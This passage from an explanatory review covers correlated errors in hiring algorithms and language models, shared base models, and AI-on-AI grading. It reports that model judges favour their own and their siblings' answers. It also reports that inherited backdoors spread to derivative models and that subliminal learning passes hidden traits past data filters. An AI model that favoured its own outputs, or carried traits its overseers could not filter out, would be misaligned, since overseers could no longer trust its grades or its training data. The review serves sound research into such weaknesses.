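The result holds only if very large errors are rare. If they are common enough, the highest score is mostly luck, and polyculture becomes close to a lottery, as Peng and Garg showed in later work. The errors must also be independent. Hedden and Raghavan note that human recruiters share biases too, for example in favour of attractive candidates and against people with foreign accents. The language models in earlier sections share many of their errors, so a polyculture of them would lose much of this advantage.

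Their main answer is that one algorithm could combine all the others. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and gave each firm's estimate an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates selected the best candidates, separate rankings did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared ranking did noticeably worse. Averaging works well because independent errors cancel out. With 25 firms, the typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√25, or 0.1.

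Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection may be that a single model explores too little. If a recruitment platform always shows the candidates who look best so far, someone with an unlucky start may never get another chance, and the mistake will go unnoticed. They model this as repeated choices between two options with unknown rewards. Suppose a group that shares all its data has a 20 per cent chance of settling permanently on the worse option. Three separate groups with the same starting data would all do so only 0.8 per cent of the time. As long as one group keeps choosing the better option, someone who can see every group's results will eventually identify it, but members of the other groups can't see those results and may go on choosing the worse one.

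Firms that share a hiring system can't all hire the same person, so some have to try other candidates. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, polyculture, where firms use different systems, did better than an ordinary shared system. A shared system that started with all the firms' information made more valuable hires than polyculture and was about as good at revealing the best candidates. But every firm in the simulation could see how the other firms' hires turned out, which real firms rarely can.

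A single algorithm can also explore deliberately, by favouring candidates whose estimates are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which such an algorithm chose a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates. An employer with one post to fill may not want to risk it on an uncertain candidate for the benefit of others, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that large online platforms already experiment in this way.

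### Do the remedies work?

A combined algorithm addresses the loss of information but not Creel and Hellman's complaint. It makes fewer mistakes, but every firm still makes the same ones, so anyone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. It may also be impractical. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining the opinions of every hiring manager would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Combining similar models also adds little. The panel of nine language models, for example, was worth about two independent votes.

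Training several models on the same data helps with only some mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from randomness in training from errors that come from the data. Retraining may help if a model rejects Ana because of an unlucky random start, but not if the data contain nobody like her. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 records includes nobody with that path is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 3,000 records it is 5 per cent. Without such examples, every model trained on the sample may reject these people. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more data can reduce this risk.

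Creel and Hellman recommend adding randomness to decisions, and Jain and colleagues support this where a choice among models or candidates is already uncertain. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Ana and the other wrongly rejects Ben. If ten firms all use the first model, Ana is rejected by every one. If each firm picks one of the two models at random, her chance of being rejected by all ten is 1 in 1,024. The firms lose almost no accuracy, but this only helps Ana if each firm picks separately and at least one of the models accepts her. When the number of jobs is fixed, randomness can't reduce the number of people left out. It can only spread the losses more widely, which has some value if the same people would otherwise lose every time.

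A recruiter who sees only the applicants a model has approved can't reverse any of its rejections. Reviewing a random sample of rejections would help, and so would letting applicants explain a career gap, as Jain and colleagues suggest. In the small example, the two firms did best when only one of them used the algorithm, so even a less accurate recruiter can be valuable. But this works only if the recruiter forms an independent opinion, and recruiters who see the model's score first may simply follow it.

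Buying from several vendors helps only to the extent that their models reject different people. If two models each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent of good applicants are rejected by both. That is halfway between the 4 per cent for independent models and the 20 per cent for identical ones. So two vendors can be better than one even if their models often make the same mistakes, which fits the simulated job market in the previous section. But in this example the second vendor helps only half as many applicants as it would if its model's errors were independent, and it doesn't help those whom both models misjudge.

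Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to encourage useful variety, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook. That is plausible when people choose the tools, but may be less so if firms leave the choice to language models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players began to differ when a game rewarded them for it, but language models stayed as alike as before.

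An employer can test two vendors' models on the same past applicants and count how many good ones both reject, but it can't see whether other employers are rejecting those people too. Jain and colleagues therefore want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to collect rejections from many firms and look for people whom all of them reject. They also suggest that competition authorities consider intervening where direct rivals use the same hiring algorithm. Creel and Hellman go further and would ban any one company's algorithm from dominating hiring or lending, but that wouldn't help if the algorithms from different companies made the same mistakes.

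## What can fail together when models share an architecture or an ancestor?

An employer that buys from two vendors may get two versions of the same model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if its developer started from the other model's weights and then trained, compressed or merged them. Sharing only an architecture or code doesn't count. Developers can also train unrelated models on the same data or with the same post-training methods.

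| What the models share | Faults that can spread |
|---|---|
| Design | Limits of the architecture itself |
| Base model | Gaps in knowledge, learned associations, memorised text, hidden backdoors |
| Data or post-training methods | Errors in the data and habits that the training rewards |

Sharing an architecture seems to matter least. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture share somewhat more of their errors, but these models often also share a base model or training data.

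Models derived from the same base model share much more than an architecture. *Inherited Weights* (2026) notes that models acquire their knowledge and cultural defaults mainly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning normally keeps the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. A derivative can also inherit a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead others, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that they carry over more readily from a base model to its derivatives than between unrelated models.

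*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether models' cognitive biases come from the base model or from fine-tuning. An example is anchoring, where a model gives a higher figure because the question mentioned a high number. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, then scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so this comparison can't separate the effect of ancestry from that of architecture. But versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose designs are much more alike, provided supporting evidence.

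Post-training can still change where a fault appears. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which answers models change under pressure from a user. Sibling models, which share a base but had different post-training, changed their answers on different questions. Each model's own late checkpoint predicted which answers it changed far better than a sibling did, and the base was the worst predictor. Both studies could be right if the base sets a model's general tendencies and post-training determines which questions trigger them.

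### Measuring shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when models grade or train other models. They needed a measure of similar behaviour that doesn't rise merely because both models are accurate. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

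Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the level we would expect from independent models:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and m is the number of options.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 70 of the questions and both are wrong on 10. If they give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10, observed agreement is 0.78, chance agreement is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.37. If their wrong answers differ on all 10, CAPA is 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, is 0.38 in both cases because it depends only on whether each model was right.

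Similarity between models is easy to misread when it isn't adjusted for accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the strongest models from four companies formed a tight group, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet. The study attributes this to shared competence, but it used raw agreement, which doesn't adjust for accuracy.

CAPA also has a weakness. It assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, so if one wrong option is especially plausible, two independent models will agree more often than CAPA expects by chance. Tieman and Markou's comparison with other models on the same questions, described earlier, avoids this problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that models with equal CAPA values can have very different error correlations.

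### Grading, teaching and the trend with capability

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65, and they were lowest for the largest judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

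This can happen without favouritism in the usual sense, because a judge without an answer key marks mistakes it shares as correct, as in the earlier grading example.

Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on the small models' answers. Across 12 pairs of models, the larger model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

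Training by their supervisors raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the supervisors' own 79.2 per cent. Training on the correct answers instead raised it to 86.3 per cent. But on questions that the models trained on correct answers still got wrong and the supervisor got right, the supervisor-trained models were right 42.2 per cent of the time. So the supervisors passed on something that the larger models didn't learn from the correct answers. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student can pass on less of this.

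To see how CAPA changes with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Preliminary results suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not make models' mistakes much more varied.

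Some of the rise could come from faulty answer keys, which can inflate CAPA as well as error agreement. With wrong keys on 5 per cent of ten-option questions, two otherwise independent models could have a CAPA of about 0.06 if each scored 30 per cent, and 0.23 if each scored 80 per cent. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly, but this doesn't rule out faulty keys, because easy questions can have them too.

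If the trend is real, it weakens the case for using one model to check another. People rely on such checks most for models that are too capable for them to find the mistakes themselves, and those models' mistakes overlap the most. The study shows only correlations, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

### Can a panel or a different judge help?

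Newer models also rank their own answers higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

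Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer, including that model itself, ranked the answer 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. If both judges in a family count equally, these averages imply that the model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher and its sibling ranked it about 1.2 places higher, so using the sibling as judge would remove little of the bias. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we can't tell whether the favoured answers are worse.

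Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar effect in four older open-weight model families, in a test where no model judged its own answers. A judge from the same family increased an answer's support by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner 55 per cent of the time.

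A panel of judges from several model families avoids some of this bias, but the judges still make some of the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on one set of sentences and beat it on the other two.

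Choosing the panel more carefully helps a little. Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models whose replies to unrelated requests had little in common. The majority vote in these groups was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other equally capable groups.

### How a love of owls passes through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" from the same base model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.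 According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original study found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's hidden states in roughly one direction. That shift makes the teacher more likely to mention owls and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it tends to write. The student learns to imitate the numbers by shifting its own hidden states in much the same direction, and so acquires the preference for owls. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the acquired trait.

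A trait's side effect on the numbers a model writes is largely specific to that model. Blank and colleagues shifted Qwen and OLMo models along each model's own directions for the same traits, then measured how well the models predicted each other's number lists. A shift improved prediction most reliably when the same model had written the lists, and OLMo's shifts made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Two models could therefore represent owls alike but differ in which numbers they associate with a preference for owls. Common ancestry matters more for this kind of transfer than general convergence does.

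A shared base may not be necessary, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different bases. Traits also pass between models in a related experiment called phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary requests and researchers remove any answers that refer to its preference. But readers can often find subtle hints of the preference in the remaining answers, and a model with any base could learn from those hints.

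The training method also matters. In one test, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time after the most restrictive form of low-rank adaptation, a common method that limits how the weights can change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concludes that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation. Feng and colleagues disagree, because other ways of constraining the training also strengthened the effect, and ordinary fine-tuning seemed mainly to need far more data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

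A favourite animal is harmless, but a developer who trains a model on text generated by a related model can't rely on filtering to keep out an unwanted trait. Using a teacher with a different base model reduces that risk, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the student may also learn more from it.

### Who supplies the base models?

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of new models adapted from existing ones, 1 per cent were built on Alibaba's Qwen family in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Over the same period, the share built on Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent and then fell to 11. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined.

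One fault would not necessarily affect 69 per cent of new models, because Qwen is a family of many models, with 66 in the Qwen3 series alone. Automated systems also inflate the download counts. On OpenRouter, a service that runs models for other developers, usage was less concentrated. DeepSeek had 31 per cent of open-model use in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27 per cent.

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that US companies are increasingly building on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, adaptable and competitive (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance,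 coding and taking inventory. *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that DoorDash used Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

The chairmen warn that companies can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They are concerned about China, but an undisclosed American base model would make shared faults just as hard to trace. Tests can sometimes confirm a suspected ancestor, but someone must first find the product and suspect where its model came from. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a method that still recognised descendants of Llama-2-7B after up to 500 billion tokens of further training.

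### Finding and repairing a fault once

Standardisation also has advantages. If a thousand products use one base model, a fault that one company discovers is a warning to the others, and they can share the cost of testing and repair. Knowing the base model also makes some checks easier. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a method for detecting backdoors that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them.

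Suppose any base model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. If ten companies each use a different base model, one company is affected on average. If all ten use the same one, the average is still one, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten are affected together. Sharing a base model reduces the expected harm only if it leads to better testing or faster repairs. If joint testing halves the chance of a fault, the average falls to 0.5 companies, but any remaining fault still affects all ten.

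Repairs don't spread automatically, because each derivative has its own copy of the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face. It proposes a safety patch that developers can add to fine-tuned models without retraining them. Someone would still have to apply the patch to every derivative, including those whose owners don't know which base model they use.

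Sharing a base is therefore most attractive when companies can find faults early and update their products quickly. It is riskier when a fault could do serious harm before anyone notices, or when the model that checks the work has the same base as the model that produced it. A company can still build on one well-tested base and check the work with a model from another family. They will share some mistakes, but probably fewer than two models with the same base would.
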